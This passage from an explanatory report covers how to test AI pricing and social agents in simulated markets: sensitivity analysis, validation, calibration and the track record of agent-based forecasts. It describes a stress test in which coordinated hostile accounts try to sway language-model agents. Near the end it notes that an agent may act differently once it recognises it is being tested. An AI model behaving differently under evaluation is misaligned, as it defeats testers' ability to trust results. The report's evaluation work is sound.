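Here Y is the failure rate, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is its average for a given value of Xᵢ. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the index as the expected reduction in variance when the tester fixes the setting Xᵢ.

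If the four combinations are equally likely, the average failure rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.12. The average is 0 with daily updates and 0.4 with hourly ones, and the variance of these two averages is 0.04. The index for update speed is therefore 0.04 / 0.12, or one third. The index for the instructions is also one third, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

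The total index adds a setting's interactions to its own effect. *SSRCA* (2025) applies it to agent-based models:

Sᵀᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all settings except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

To calculate the total index for update speed, the tester holds the instructions fixed and changes only the speed. The variance is 0.16 when sellers undercut and 0 when they protect their margins, an average of 0.08. Dividing this average by the overall variance, 0.12, gives a total index of two thirds.

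The drawback is the number of runs, which according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) grows in proportion to r(p + 2), where p is the number of settings and r the number of samples. Eight settings and 500 samples would need about 5,000 configurations, and a simulation with random outcomes may need several runs of each. To reduce the number, the tester can fit a faster statistical model to a limited set of runs and analyse that instead. The tester can also pick the three settings they most suspect of affecting the results, give each two values and test all eight combinations, which takes 240 runs at 30 runs each. Either way, the indices depend on the ranges the tester chooses. For example, if no simulated seller ever undercuts within those ranges, both settings will seem harmless.

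### A protocol fixed in advance

Testers who try many settings and measures will eventually find something striking by chance. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, guarded against this by fixing their protocol before they saw the results. They had already run 80 exploratory trials to find questions worth testing, and they kept those trials out of the final analysis.

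In each trial of the study, released in August, 12 honest agents wrote short posts about a platform policy for six rounds, voted on each other's posts and updated their opinions. The study ran 448 trials, covering every combination of seven open-weight models, four topics, four seeds and four conditions. In one condition a single hostile account argued for one side, and in another four did. Hostile posts received exactly 60 views in both conditions, so any advantage of using four accounts could not come from being seen more often.

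The researchers measured how far the honest agents' opinions moved towards the hostile side, on a scale from −3 to +3. With the four smaller models, four coordinated accounts moved opinions 0.057 further than one account did (95 per cent confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With the three larger models, they moved opinions 0.040 less (−0.113 to 0.035). The protocol required the effect to be positive overall, in at least three of the four smaller models and in at least two thirds of the topics. It was positive in only two of the four topics, so the researchers reported no reliable advantage for the coordinated accounts.

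This is fairly good evidence against a large advantage in groups like these, but weak evidence about real campaigns, which often use many accounts to reach more people. The agents also ran on small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. In both sets of models, however, agents' wording became slightly more alike when they saw a feed of popular posts than when they saw only the topic.

In the exploratory trials, a keyword search for a piece of misinformation found no matches in the honest agents' posts, although some had closely paraphrased it. Two language models acting as judges then agreed on only 43.6 per cent of their labels and disagreed on the direction of the treatment's effect, so the researchers dropped the comparison. When a failure criterion relies on a language model's judgement, agreement between judges needs to be checked before anyone trusts the failure rate.

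### What to record

Wolfrath and colleagues want authors to give the exact version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o", and the date on which they used it. An ecosystem simulation has many more parts, so a report on one should include:

- the version, host and sampling settings of every model, with the dates of the runs
- the code, the seeds, the starting population and every prompt in full
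- every raw answer, including unreadable ones, and what the software did with them
- the failure criterion and the analysis plan, with evidence of when the testers fixed them
- the number of runs in each condition, and the reason for discarding any run
- the settings the testers varied, and the ones they left alone

Usman and Williamson come close to this standard. They released every post, vote and record of who saw what from the 448 trials. They also set in advance a warning threshold of 5 per cent for unreadable answers, and the rates were about 1 per cent or lower.

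With such records, other people can apply a different failure criterion to the same runs even after the vendor has retired the model. But they can rerun the test only with a model that still exists. A company testing a closed model could therefore repeat a few runs with an open-weight model and archive its weights. Later testers could then check that their own set-up reproduces those runs before replacing the archived model with a new one.

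## Comparing the simulation with reality

A price war can occur in a simulation under every seed, model and prompt tested and still have no counterpart on the real website. Testers therefore also need to validate the simulation by checking whether it resembles the real system closely enough for its purpose. For example, a company that wants to know whether its pricing agent could start a price war needs simulated sellers that react to each other's prices as real ones do, but it doesn't need them to write realistic product descriptions.

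### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

The easiest check is to show the simulation to people who know the real system. If experienced sellers find a simulated market absurd, something is probably wrong, but their finding it believable shows only that it has no obvious mistakes. A language model can write fluent haggling messages while cutting prices twice as fast as any real shop, and a panel reading them may not notice. Larooij and Törnberg also note that untrained people are poor at recognising AI-generated text, and that researchers can make the test easier to pass by not showing raters real and simulated texts side by side.

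Testers can also compare the simulation's inputs, such as the number of shops and their costs, with real data. Correct inputs make the starting conditions realistic, but the simulation can still diverge from reality as it runs. For example, the simulated town in Nepal was a copy of a real district, but its residents saved far more of a windfall than people typically do.

A tester can check individual behaviour by putting a simulated agent and its real counterpart in the same situation and comparing what they do. If they match, the simulated agent is a good substitute in that kind of situation. Even if every agent matches, the simulated group can behave differently from the real one when its members are connected differently. For example, simulated sellers may react correctly to every price they see, but if they see the prices of all forty-nine rivals while real sellers watch only the three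 cheapest, a price cut will spread differently in the simulation.

The fourth check is whether the whole simulation reproduces known patterns, such as the statistical regularities of market prices. Passing shows that the simulated mechanism could produce the pattern, but an unrealistic mechanism often can too. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, rebuilt a published market model in which the exchange matches orders only after all traders have placed theirs for that minute, whereas real exchanges match orders continuously during the day. The model's slower traders also typically ordered less than one share. Its prices still had the frequent extreme changes and clusters of volatility found in real markets.

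This check is weaker still for language models, whose training data may include descriptions of the pattern. A tester who compares only the direction of an effect can also miss a difference in its size. The social media simulator OASIS reproduced people's tendency to follow others' earlier likes and dislikes, but according to Larooij and Törnberg, the tendency was stronger among the agents than among people.

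A better test uses data that the tester did not use to build or tune the simulation. If the simulation uses a language model, the data must also be absent from the model's training data, for example because they were collected after the model was trained. A good match then shows that the simulation does more than repeat what it was fitted to. But a flawed simulation can still pass if the new data resemble the old. For example, a simulation in which every shop adds 20 per cent to the wholesale cost may predict next month's kettle prices well, as long as no real seller starts a price war.

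The strongest check is to predict the effect of a real change before making it. Suppose the simulation predicts that prices will rise by 1 euro if the website raises its fee by 1 euro per kettle, and they do. The tester now knows that the simulation gets the effect of this change right, which is close to what a company wants to know before it releases an agent. But the simulated shops may each have added the fee to their costs, while on the real website one large shop did so and the rest copied its price. Both processes lead to the same rise in price, but they would lead to different results if the large shop handed its pricing to an AI agent.

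### Calibration by simulated moments

Some settings of a simulation are impossible to observe directly, such as the share of shops that undercut their rivals. Calibration means choosing values for these settings that make the simulation's output resemble real data. Economists often do this with the simulated method of moments. A moment is a summary statistic, such as the average price. The tester runs the simulation with many different settings and keeps those with the smallest distance from the real moments:

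J(θ) = [m(θ) − m*]ᵀ W [m(θ) − m*]

Here θ stands for the settings, m(θ) for the simulated moments averaged over several runs, m* for the real moments, and W for a matrix of weights. If errors in the moments are unrelated, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of squared differences:

J(θ) = w₁(m₁(θ) − m₁*)² + w₂(m₂(θ) − m₂*)² + …

The usual weight is 1 divided by the variance of the real moment, so moments the tester can measure precisely count for more. Suppose the average kettle price on the real website is 92 euros, with a standard error of 1 euro. Suppose also that 30 per cent of shops change their price on a given day, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The weights are then 1/1² = 1 and 1/0.02² = 2,500. The tester tries three values for the share of shops that undercut.

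| Shops that undercut | Average price (euros) | Shops changing price per day | Distance with these weights | Distance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.50 | 29% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 91.00 | 36% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 88.00 | 42% | 52.0 | 16.01 |

In the first row, for example, the weighted distance is 1 × 1.5² + 2,500 × 0.01² = 2.5. The best setting is 10 per cent with these weights but 20 per cent with equal weights. With equal weights, a difference of 1 euro counts as much as a difference of 100 percentage points, so the average price almost entirely determines the result.

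Real calibrations have more settings and need many runs. Platt and Gebbie tuned ten settings to match five moments, using a week of prices for one share on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. One of their search methods took 250 steps and ran the simulation five times for each set of values it tried, so each search needed at least 1,250 runs. With 1,000 agents at WolfSociety's prices, one such search would cost roughly $90,000 to $190,000. Searching with a surrogate of the whole simulation is cheaper. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (Habtemariam, 2026) does this with seven moments.

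### Different mechanisms, same fit

Platt and Gebbie repeated their search 20 times from different starting points. More than half of the searches ended about equally far from the real data, but the settings they found were surprisingly different. The best result from this method and the best from a second one differed by a factor of 17 in how strongly trend-following traders react to a price change. Both came reasonably close to the real prices on most statistical moments, but a firm that used them to test a large sale could get very different answers, because how strongly trend followers react helps determine how far the price falls.

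Part of the problem is that five moments can't determine ten settings, just as five equations can't determine ten unknowns. But Platt and Gebbie found the same problem when they tuned only four settings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that besides having enough moments, the settings must affect those moments in different ways. If more undercutting shops and deeper price cuts change both moments in the same proportions, the tester can't tell which one caused the change, however much data there is on those moments.

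Ecologists have long faced the same difficulty, and many respond with pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to match several patterns at once. For example, populations of small mammals such as voles rise and fall in cycles, which many mechanisms can produce. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* suggests also checking whether the model's cycles change with weather, latitude and type of predator as real ones do. A model that produces cycles through the wrong mechanism will probably fail some of these checks.

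A model of a tropical forest shows how much this can narrow the choice. In *Moving beyond abundance distributions*, 2,375 sets of parameter values matched the forest's death rate, its number of species and how common each species was, but many of them put the trees in the wrong places. Only 42 sets remained when the researchers also required the model to match most of the spatial patterns.

Suppose prices in the kettle market fall by 20 per cent in a month. The sellers' programs may be undercutting each other, or the wholesale price may have dropped. If the programs are undercutting each other, most cuts should come soon after a rival's cut, and kettles that only one shop sells should stay at the same price. If the wholesale price has dropped, those kettles should get cheaper too. A simulation that matches the overall fall, the timing of the cuts and the prices of kettles that only one shop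 sells is much harder to dismiss than one that matches only the overall fall.

The patterns have to arise from the agents' interaction. If the tester programs sellers to respond within an hour of a rival's price cut, seeing them do so is no evidence for the model. Building a deliberately wrong version also helps, since *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* argues that modellers should be able to show that incorrect assumptions fit badly. If a version without undercutting matches the patterns equally well, matching them doesn't show that undercutting was the cause.

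### The dispute over language models as people

Many simulations with language models have used only the weaker checks. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represented people. Fifteen relied only on subjective validation, such as a researcher's opinion that the behaviour seemed realistic, and 22 used it as their main method. Some researchers had a language model judge whether the agents were believable. Most studies reported a single run.

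Other researchers compared their simulations with real data but chose the wrong data. Several social media simulations were meant to show how a platform's algorithm affects its users, but the researchers checked whether the simulated posts read like human ones. Data on when users share posts and how they react to what they see would be much more relevant to that purpose.

Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make validation harder. They worry about the models' opacity, stereotypes and memory of published results, and also that a model may behave erratically in scenarios unlike anything in its training data. Markets full of AI agents have little precedent, so this last concern is serious for them. Larooij and Törnberg also point out that modellers traditionally justified a simulation either by fitting it carefully to data or by keeping it so simple that anyone could follow the mechanism.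 Simulations with language models are hard to fit to data and far from simple.

One person classified all the studies in the review. The search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover the more careful work of 2026. But *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a 2026 position paper, still finds no consensus on how to validate such simulations.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for simulating people with language models. It names five problems: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced in non-human ways, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. It considers all five tractable and cites some impressive results. Across 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans, GPT-4's predictions of the effects correlated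 at 0.91 with the real effects, after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 0.84 for lay people's predictions. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model, which predicted that person's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

However, predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still have large errors. If a model predicts every effect to be twice its real size, the correlation is still perfect. A tester who wants to know how far prices will fall needs the model to get the size of effects right as well as their ranking.

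Anthis and colleagues suggest giving the model detailed information about each person, training it on social science data, and asking it to predict people's behavior as an expert rather than play the part of a person. They also want researchers to publish predictions before collecting human data. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false alarm does little harm.

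The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Larooij and Törnberg also see a use for these simulations in early exploration. They also draw on different evidence. The main successes that Anthis and colleagues cite are predictions of how people respond in surveys and experiments, while Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies in which agents don't interact, including the one with 1,052 interviews. A model can predict how people answer a survey and still fail to reproduce what happens when they trade with each other for a month.

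*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that the predictions are accurate but argues that they don't reveal the mechanism. The model may have memorized similar results, followed the role its prompt implied, or produced the outcome through interaction between agents. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants a forecast, but it matters to a tester who wants to prevent a failure, because a remedy that changes the interaction won't change what the model has memorized.

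### Agent societies against human experiments

The most direct evidence on interacting agents comes from SILICA, a benchmark from August 2026. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 language models through five tasks that psychologists and economists have used with people. The benchmark includes 9,115 runs. For most quantities, Bin Tareaf decided before the runs how close a model had to come to the human result to count as a match.

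The tasks were:

- a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten rounds
- a public goods game, in which four agents receive 20 points per round and choose how much to put into a shared pool
- bargaining games, in which one agent offers another a share of a sum or decides how much to give away
- the 11–20 game, in which players request between 11 and 20 points and receive a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than their opponent
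- a naming game, in which 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a common name

| Measure | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Contribution to the pool, first round | 50% of points | 8 of 11 |
| Contribution to the pool, last round | 15% of points | 0 of 11 |
| Offer that the other player can reject | 40% of the sum | 1 of 12 |
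| Gift that the other player can't reject | 28% of the sum | 0 of 12 |
| Group settles on a common name | Always | 10 of 12, in most runs |
| Committed minority needed to change the name | 21–25% of the group | 0 of 7 |

The pool results are the most revealing. Each point contributed to the pool pays 0.4 points to each of the four members, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor loses 0.6. People typically start by contributing about half and give less in later rounds. Most of the models also started near half, but seven of the 11 were contributing more by the end, and only one was contributing less. Testing only the first round would have made most of these agents seem like good stand-ins for people.

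Interventions can also affect models differently from people. In an experiment with people, contributions rose when players could pay to punish each other. Among the models, punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine cases where a comparison was possible. A platform that used such agents to test penalties for dishonest sellers might reject a rule that would work on people.

Agents with a simple rule, to contribute more when others do, behaved more like people than most of the language models did. Their contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, much as people's do. For customers whose behaviour is well understood, such a rule may therefore be a better stand-in than a language model, though it can't write a complaint or be misled by a fake review.

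The benchmark also shows how easily a tester can misunderstand why agents behave as they do. Six models settled on a name as early as the software could detect, apparently without negotiation. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were recalling a known experiment. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and in the five models with detailed records, all the agents had picked the first name from the start. When each agent saw the list in a different order, these five models still agreed on a name, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, which revealed a negotiation that the identical lists had hidden.

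All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the scores don't show how the best current models would do. Larger models did not consistently do better. Within one family, the largest model came closest to people's choices in the 11–20 game, where models often make nearly identical requests, but it contributed nothing in the last round of the pool game. The human results also come mostly from Western university participants. Bin Tareaf concludes that societies of these agents can support only exploratory claims, which is close to what Anthis and colleagues recommend.

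### When the real agents are in the simulation

A company testing its own pricing agent only needs to check that the agent acts in the simulation as it does on the real platform. If the agent already has a trial record, the company can recreate 1,000 situations from that record in the simulation and compare the agent's choices with its original ones. Suppose the agent cut the price in 30 per cent of the real cases but does so in 45 per cent of the simulated ones. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the simulation probably leaves out something the agent responds to, such as a tool or an earlier message.

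The other checks are still necessary because the simulation still uses stand-ins for customers and rival agents. Logs from platforms where agents already trade could help with most of these checks.

| Check | Agent under test | Stand-ins | What platform logs could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Copy the deployed settings | Estimate numbers and activity | Active accounts, response times, sales |
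| Individual behaviour | Replay recorded situations | Compare with real customers and rivals | Offers and the replies to them |
| Patterns in the whole | Still necessary | Still necessary | The order and size of price changes |
| New data | Still necessary | Still necessary | A later month that the tester has set aside |
| Response to a change | Easy to test alone, harder in a group | Still necessary | Fee changes, outages, updates to agents |

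Larooij and Törnberg's review includes a study of Chirper.ai, a social network of chatbots, in which He, Wallis and Rathje examined whether the chatbots connect mainly with others like themselves, as people do. Moltbook could supply similar data on a much larger scale. But both are social platforms, so their logs would be little help in checking how agents set prices.

Even a marketplace's own logs record only what a rival's agent offered, not its instructions or everything it had read before making the offer, so the tester can't fully replay its decision. The logs also cover many ordinary days and few crises, if any, so a simulation can match them closely and still be wrong about a crash. The match may also not last once vendors update their agents.

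Those updates can also provide a strong test. If a vendor releases a new pricing agent on 1 March, the tester can build the simulation from February's logs, replace the old agent with the new one, and predict March's prices. Kettles that the vendor's agents don't price can help show what else changed that month. The test needs the vendor's cooperation or a good stand-in for the new agent, but it involves almost the same prediction the company needs for its own release, which is how this market will change when a new agent enters it.

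## What agent-based models have and have not foreseen

Long before language models, a few teams used simulations to predict how a real system would respond to a change. Some published their predictions before the outcome was known, so they could be checked against what happened. Their record is the best guide to how far a company can trust a similar prediction about its own AI agents.

A prediction counts most if it appeared before the event, was specific enough to be proved wrong, and was more accurate than a simpler method, such as assuming that nothing would change. A model that reproduces a past crisis offers an explanation, which can be useful, but its makers knew the outcome while building it. A retrospective forecast falls in between. The modellers give the simulation only data from before a certain date and compare its output with what followed, but they may still choose rules that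 fit the outcome they already know.

### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

In the late 1990s, US share prices moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, and the markets were considering steps of one cent. Vincent Darley, Alexander Outkin and others at BiosGroup built a model to find out how the smaller steps would affect Nasdaq. They presented results in March 2000, and Nasdaq began the switch on 12 March 2001.

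*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a market in a single share. Investors receive a noisy signal of the share's value, and market makers set the prices at which they will buy and sell. Some agents learn from experience, and new strategies enter when an agent goes bankrupt. The team had access to Nasdaq records, rarely seen by outsiders, that identified the market maker behind each trade. Simple rules reproduced some market makers' behaviour with a precision of 60 to 70 per cent.

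The model also included "parasites", traders who outbid the highest current bid by the smallest allowed price step. Suppose a fund wants to buy 15,000 shares at 10.00 dollars. A parasite bids 10.01 for 100 shares and buys first. If the price then seems about to fall, it sells those shares to the fund at 10.00 and loses one cent per share, compared with 6.25 cents under the old price steps.

The team made six main predictions:

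| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect the share's value less accurately | Disputed |
| Trading volume will rise by 15 to 600 per cent | Rose 1 per cent at first, and was never more than 10 per cent above its 2000 level in the next four years |
| The effect on investors' wealth will be unclear | Trading costs fell for most investors, but some reported higher costs |
| Market makers will suddenly change their strategies | Yes, according to Outkin |
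| Gaps between buying and selling prices may cluster more at certain values | Outkin reports clustering in the quoted prices |
| Parasites may do better | Probably |

In *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, Outkin (2019) counts five of the six predictions as correct but does not say which one was wrong. It was almost certainly the one about trading volume, because the 2012 paper gives supporting evidence for the other five.

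The early figure for volume comes from Nasdaq's own study, as reported in PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch*. The later ones come from *Securities Markets* (2005), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Compared with 2000, average daily volume was 9.8 per cent higher in 2001, 0.1 per cent higher in 2002, 2.9 per cent lower in 2003 and 3.2 per cent higher in 2004. In three of those four years, a forecast of no change would have been closer than the bottom of the model's range. Volume is also a poor measure of the effect of the smaller steps, since it had risen by 64 per cent between 1999 and 2000 without them.

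The prediction about the accuracy of prices is hard to check because nobody knows a share's true value in a real market. In the simulation, the modellers know that value and can measure how far the price strays from it. Outkin calls the evidence for less accurate prices strong but indirect. Other findings suggest otherwise, though they don't measure quite what the model predicted. GAO found that hourly price changes on Nasdaq became smaller, with the typical standard deviation falling from 0.97 to 0.75 per cent. Gibson, Singh and Yerramilli (2003) also cite a study that found no deterioration in several measures of market quality.

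The prediction about parasites was more accurate. The average number of Nasdaq shares displayed at the best prices fell by about two thirds soon after the change, and many traders told GAO that large investors now hid their orders for fear of parasites. But an academic had predicted both effects in 1997, reasoning that smaller steps make it cheaper to jump the queue. The team had also seen a sudden change of strategy before, in trading data from 1997, when the step shrank from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth.

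The clearest effect of the change was a fall in the average gap between the best buying and selling prices, from 7.8 to 3.8 cents. This was not among the six predictions, but it was no surprise, since gaps had also narrowed after the previous reduction. The model had some success in predicting the direction of several effects, but very little in predicting their size. A company with a similar result could reasonably prepare for parasites, but it shouldn't rely on a forecast of seven times the traffic when deciding how many servers to buy.

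### The 2008 crisis, explained afterwards

No well-known agent-based model forecast the financial crisis of 2008. Banks and investors had agent-based models of mortgages, but they used them to predict when households would repay their loans early, which matters to anyone who owns the loans. Such a model can predict early repayment well for years without simulating how house prices respond to lending.

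Geanakoplos, Axtell and colleagues cited twenty years of success with those models when they began building one of the housing market around Washington, D.C. Their first paper, in 2012, tentatively concluded that the boom and bust of 1997 to 2007 resulted largely from changes in leverage, and less from interest rates. Leverage is how much people can borrow relative to the value of the house. A family with 20,000 dollars in savings can bid 100,000 dollars for a house if lenders require a 20 per cent deposit, and 400,000 if they require 5 per cent.

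The model has 1.6 million households and 1 million houses, with household characteristics based on census, tax and survey data (Geanakoplos 2014, in *Research in Economics After the Crisis*). Modellers can rerun the boom with lending terms held at their original level, then again with interest rates held constant, to see which change removes more of the boom, a comparison they could not make in a real city.

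However, this is an explanation, not a forecast. *An Agent-Based Model of the Housing Market Bubble in Metropolitan Washington, D.C.* (Axtell, Farmer and colleagues, 2014) used property sales from 1997 to 2009 as the target for the model's output, so a good match with those sales can't also serve as an independent test. Geanakoplos had also argued before the crisis, from theory alone, that swings in leverage drive booms and crashes. The simulation quantified that idea for a real city. A stronger test would be to predict what happens to prices when a regulator next changes the minimum deposit.

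### The UK's first lockdown

The UK went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. In late May, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020) forecast in *Production networks and epidemic spreading* that the country's output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than in the last quarter of 2019. In August, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) first estimated the fall at 22.1 per cent, then revised it to 21.8 per cent in September (ONS, 2020).

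Rival forecasts were much further off. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) puts the median forecast of institutions and financial firms at a fall of 16.6 per cent and the Bank of England's at 30 per cent. The 2020 paper had given about 15 and 25 per cent for its rivals. Pichler and colleagues' forecast was more accurate than its rivals with either set of figures.

The forecast was specific and came before the official figure, although more than half the quarter had passed. Everyone knew about the lockdown by then, so the task was to estimate its effects. The rival forecasts also date from May, so they had much the same advantage.

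The model closely resembles an agent-based model but has only one representative firm for each of 55 industries and one household for the whole country. Each simulated day, the firms hire or lay off workers, order supplies, produce what they can, share it among their customers and update their stocks. They follow rules of thumb rather than calculating an optimal plan.

The most important rule determines what happens when supplies run short. Economists often assume a fixed recipe, in which the scarcest input limits production:

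output ≤ min over all inputs j of ( Sⱼ / Aⱼ )

Sⱼ is the firm's stock of input j, and Aⱼ is the amount it needs for each unit of output. Suppose a steelworks has enough iron and energy to make 100 tonnes, but its canteen supplier can provide only a fifth of the usual meals. Under the fixed recipe, the works can make only 20 tonnes. Applying this rule to the whole economy produced a simulated fall in output of roughly 70 per cent over six months of lockdown.

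Pichler and colleagues avoided this absurd result by having industry analysts rate whether each industry could keep producing for two months without supplies from each of the others. The forecast then applied the formula only to inputs the analysts rated as critical. The steelworks' critical inputs are iron and energy, so it can still make 100 tonnes without the canteen.

The 2021 paper examines whether the forecast was right or just lucky by comparing 30 versions of the model, which combine six assumptions about which workers could still work with five rules about inputs. Two versions overstated the fall by about 30 percentage points, and the other 28 missed by up to roughly 10 points in either direction. The original forecast was among the best for the economy as a whole, with an error of 0.6 points. But its average error for a single industry was 13.5 points, so many of the industry errors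 must have cancelled out.

Even the version that the researchers preferred in hindsight was badly wrong about some industries. It put car production at 63 per cent of normal, when the actual figure was just over 20 per cent, and air transport at about 50 per cent, when the actual figure was 3 per cent. A parts supplier relying on the car figure would have greatly overestimated demand, however accurate the national total was.

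The forecast also benefited from a lucky assumption. It used an Italian list of essential industries, which was stricter than the UK's rules. Many British factories closed voluntarily, so the list described what they did better than a literal reading of the UK's rules would have.

Still, the model got some difficult cases right. The lockdown barely restricted workers in public administration or in some scientific and technical services. Public administration kept going because the government kept paying for it, while the technical services shrank to about 75 per cent of normal because their business customers ordered less. The model reproduced this difference, which nobody could have worked out from the restrictions alone.

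The survey of critical inputs also seems to have improved the forecast. The model would have been about as far off as the median rival if it had kept the same assumptions about workers but used a simpler rule that lets any input replace any other. This is fairly good evidence that the structure of the supply network mattered, although it comes from a single event and a comparison made afterwards.

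### Austria, quarter by quarter

One good forecast can be luck, so it helps to have many. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and three other economists published an agent-based model of Austria with millions of simulated people and firms, built from national accounts, census records and business statistics. They tested it on past quarters. For each one, they gave the model only data from before that date and had it forecast output, inflation and other quantities for the following quarters. They then moved the starting date forward and repeated the procedure.

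Poledna and colleagues compared the results of their agent-based model with those of two standard tools. One, a vector autoregression, predicts each quantity from its own recent values and those of a few others, without any theory of how the economy works. The other, which central banks often use, represents households and firms as planners that make the best choice given what they expect. The researchers described theirs as the first agent-based model that could compete with both.

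The agent-based model's forecasts are competitive with those of a vector autoregression but not much better, and the vector autoregression needs only a few columns of data. Anyone who just wants next year's growth rate therefore has little reason to simulate millions of agents. The agent-based model is more useful for questions that the simpler model can't answer. Poledna and colleagues also used it to forecast how Austria's lockdown would affect each industry, and a method that extrapolates from past quarters has no data from an earlier lockdown to use. A new population of AI agents would pose the same problem, since there would be no record of its past behavior.

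### CovidSim and the deaths that lockdown prevented

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything about it. This is probably the best-known figure from any agent-based model. Imperial's model, later released as CovidSim, simulated individuals who could infect each other at home, school, work and elsewhere.

That number was a projection of what would happen under a condition that never held, because the country locked down a week later. The far lower death toll that spring therefore doesn't show whether the projection was right or wrong.

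A much simpler method gives nearly the same figure. If each infected person initially infects R others, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies this textbook equation:

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

Imperial assumed an R of 2.4, which gives a z, the share of people infected, of about 0.88. It also assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. In a population of 65 million, that makes 0.88 × 0.009 × 65 million, or about 515,000 deaths. The detailed simulation was necessary to estimate how much difference closing schools or isolating households would make, because the equation for z doesn't include schools or households.

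Those more detailed answers depended heavily on the model's settings. In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim, which has 940 parameters. Only 19 of them accounted for most of the variation in the output, but the model could magnify uncertainty about them up to threefold, so 10 per cent uncertainty in the inputs could become 30 per cent uncertainty in predicted deaths. A government choosing between policies needed that range as well as the central estimate. Reducing the uncertainty is more feasible when it mostly requires careful measurement of 19 parameters rather than all 940.

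### What the better forecasts had in common

The Nasdaq model started from records of individual market makers' trades, and the lockdown model started from tables of what each industry buys from every other. In both cases the modellers also knew exactly what was about to change or had just changed, whereas nobody in 2005 could have named the date or nature of the shock that would end the housing boom. The lockdown forecast, the more precise of the two, looked only a few weeks ahead, so firms and households had little time to invent new ways of working.

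A company about to release a pricing agent is in a fairly good position by this standard, because it knows what will change and when, and it can limit its forecast to the first few weeks. But it often lacks measurements of the market's structure, such as which rivals' prices each kettle seller watches. Without them, its task is closer to modelling the economy without the tables of who buys from whom.

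The cases also suggest which parts of a forecast to trust. The Nasdaq team mostly predicted the direction of change correctly, but the one effect size it gave was wrong. Pichler and colleagues were right about the total, though often not about its parts. A tester should therefore state in advance whether the release decision depends on a direction, a total or the outcome for one group, and look for past forecasts that got that kind of result right.

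### The forecasts nobody hears about

Five famous cases are a poor sample, because modellers have much more reason to write a second paper about a forecast that came true than about one that failed. Outkin is also judging his own team's model, and he counts a prediction that the effect on wealth would be "ambiguous" as a success.

If enough teams make forecasts, one can be impressively accurate by chance alone. Suppose 20 teams each have a 10 per cent probability of landing within one percentage point of the true figure by luck. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and that team's paper is the one people will remember. In May 2020, Pichler and colleagues listed six other recent pandemic models that also used data on trade between industries. They covered various countries and asked somewhat different questions, but nobody can work out a success rate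 for the whole group from the one that did well in the UK.

The share of published forecasts that came true is therefore probably higher than the share of all forecasts that did. A company can avoid this bias in its own work by recording and dating every forecast before the event, then scoring them all against a simple rule such as "no change". After ten releases, it will learn more about its simulator from that record than from any of the five cases here.

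### Language-model simulations

There is very little comparable evidence for simulations with language models. Researchers have checked them using surveys, experiments and games, but these don't show whether the simulations can forecast how a market or platform will respond to a particular change. The agents are also new, so there have been few events to forecast.

Retrospective tests like the Austrian one are harder to trust with language models, because a current model's training data probably includes accounts of the lockdown and the papers that forecast its effects. Researchers can use a model trained before the event, but it may behave differently from the agents a company wants to deploy. The cleanest test for current models is to forecast an event that hasn't happened yet.

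In October 2025, before shopping agents were common, the Magentic Marketplace researchers predicted a race to reply fastest, which is one candidate. They gave no date or size, and someone who runs a shop might have guessed it without a simulation. A more precise prediction would be, for example, that within six months of a platform admitting shopping agents, the median seller's reply time will fall by half while prices stay within 2 per cent of their previous level. That could then be checked against the platform's own logs.

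## When agents and people change after the test

A forecast for the first six months after a release is only useful if the real agents and customers still behave as the simulated ones did. They may not, because vendors update their models, agents learn from each other, people adapt to the agents, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This last problem can occur even if nothing changes after the test, since a simulation that matches the real market perfectly can still record behaviour that the agent won't show in deployment.

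### Updates, learning and adaptation

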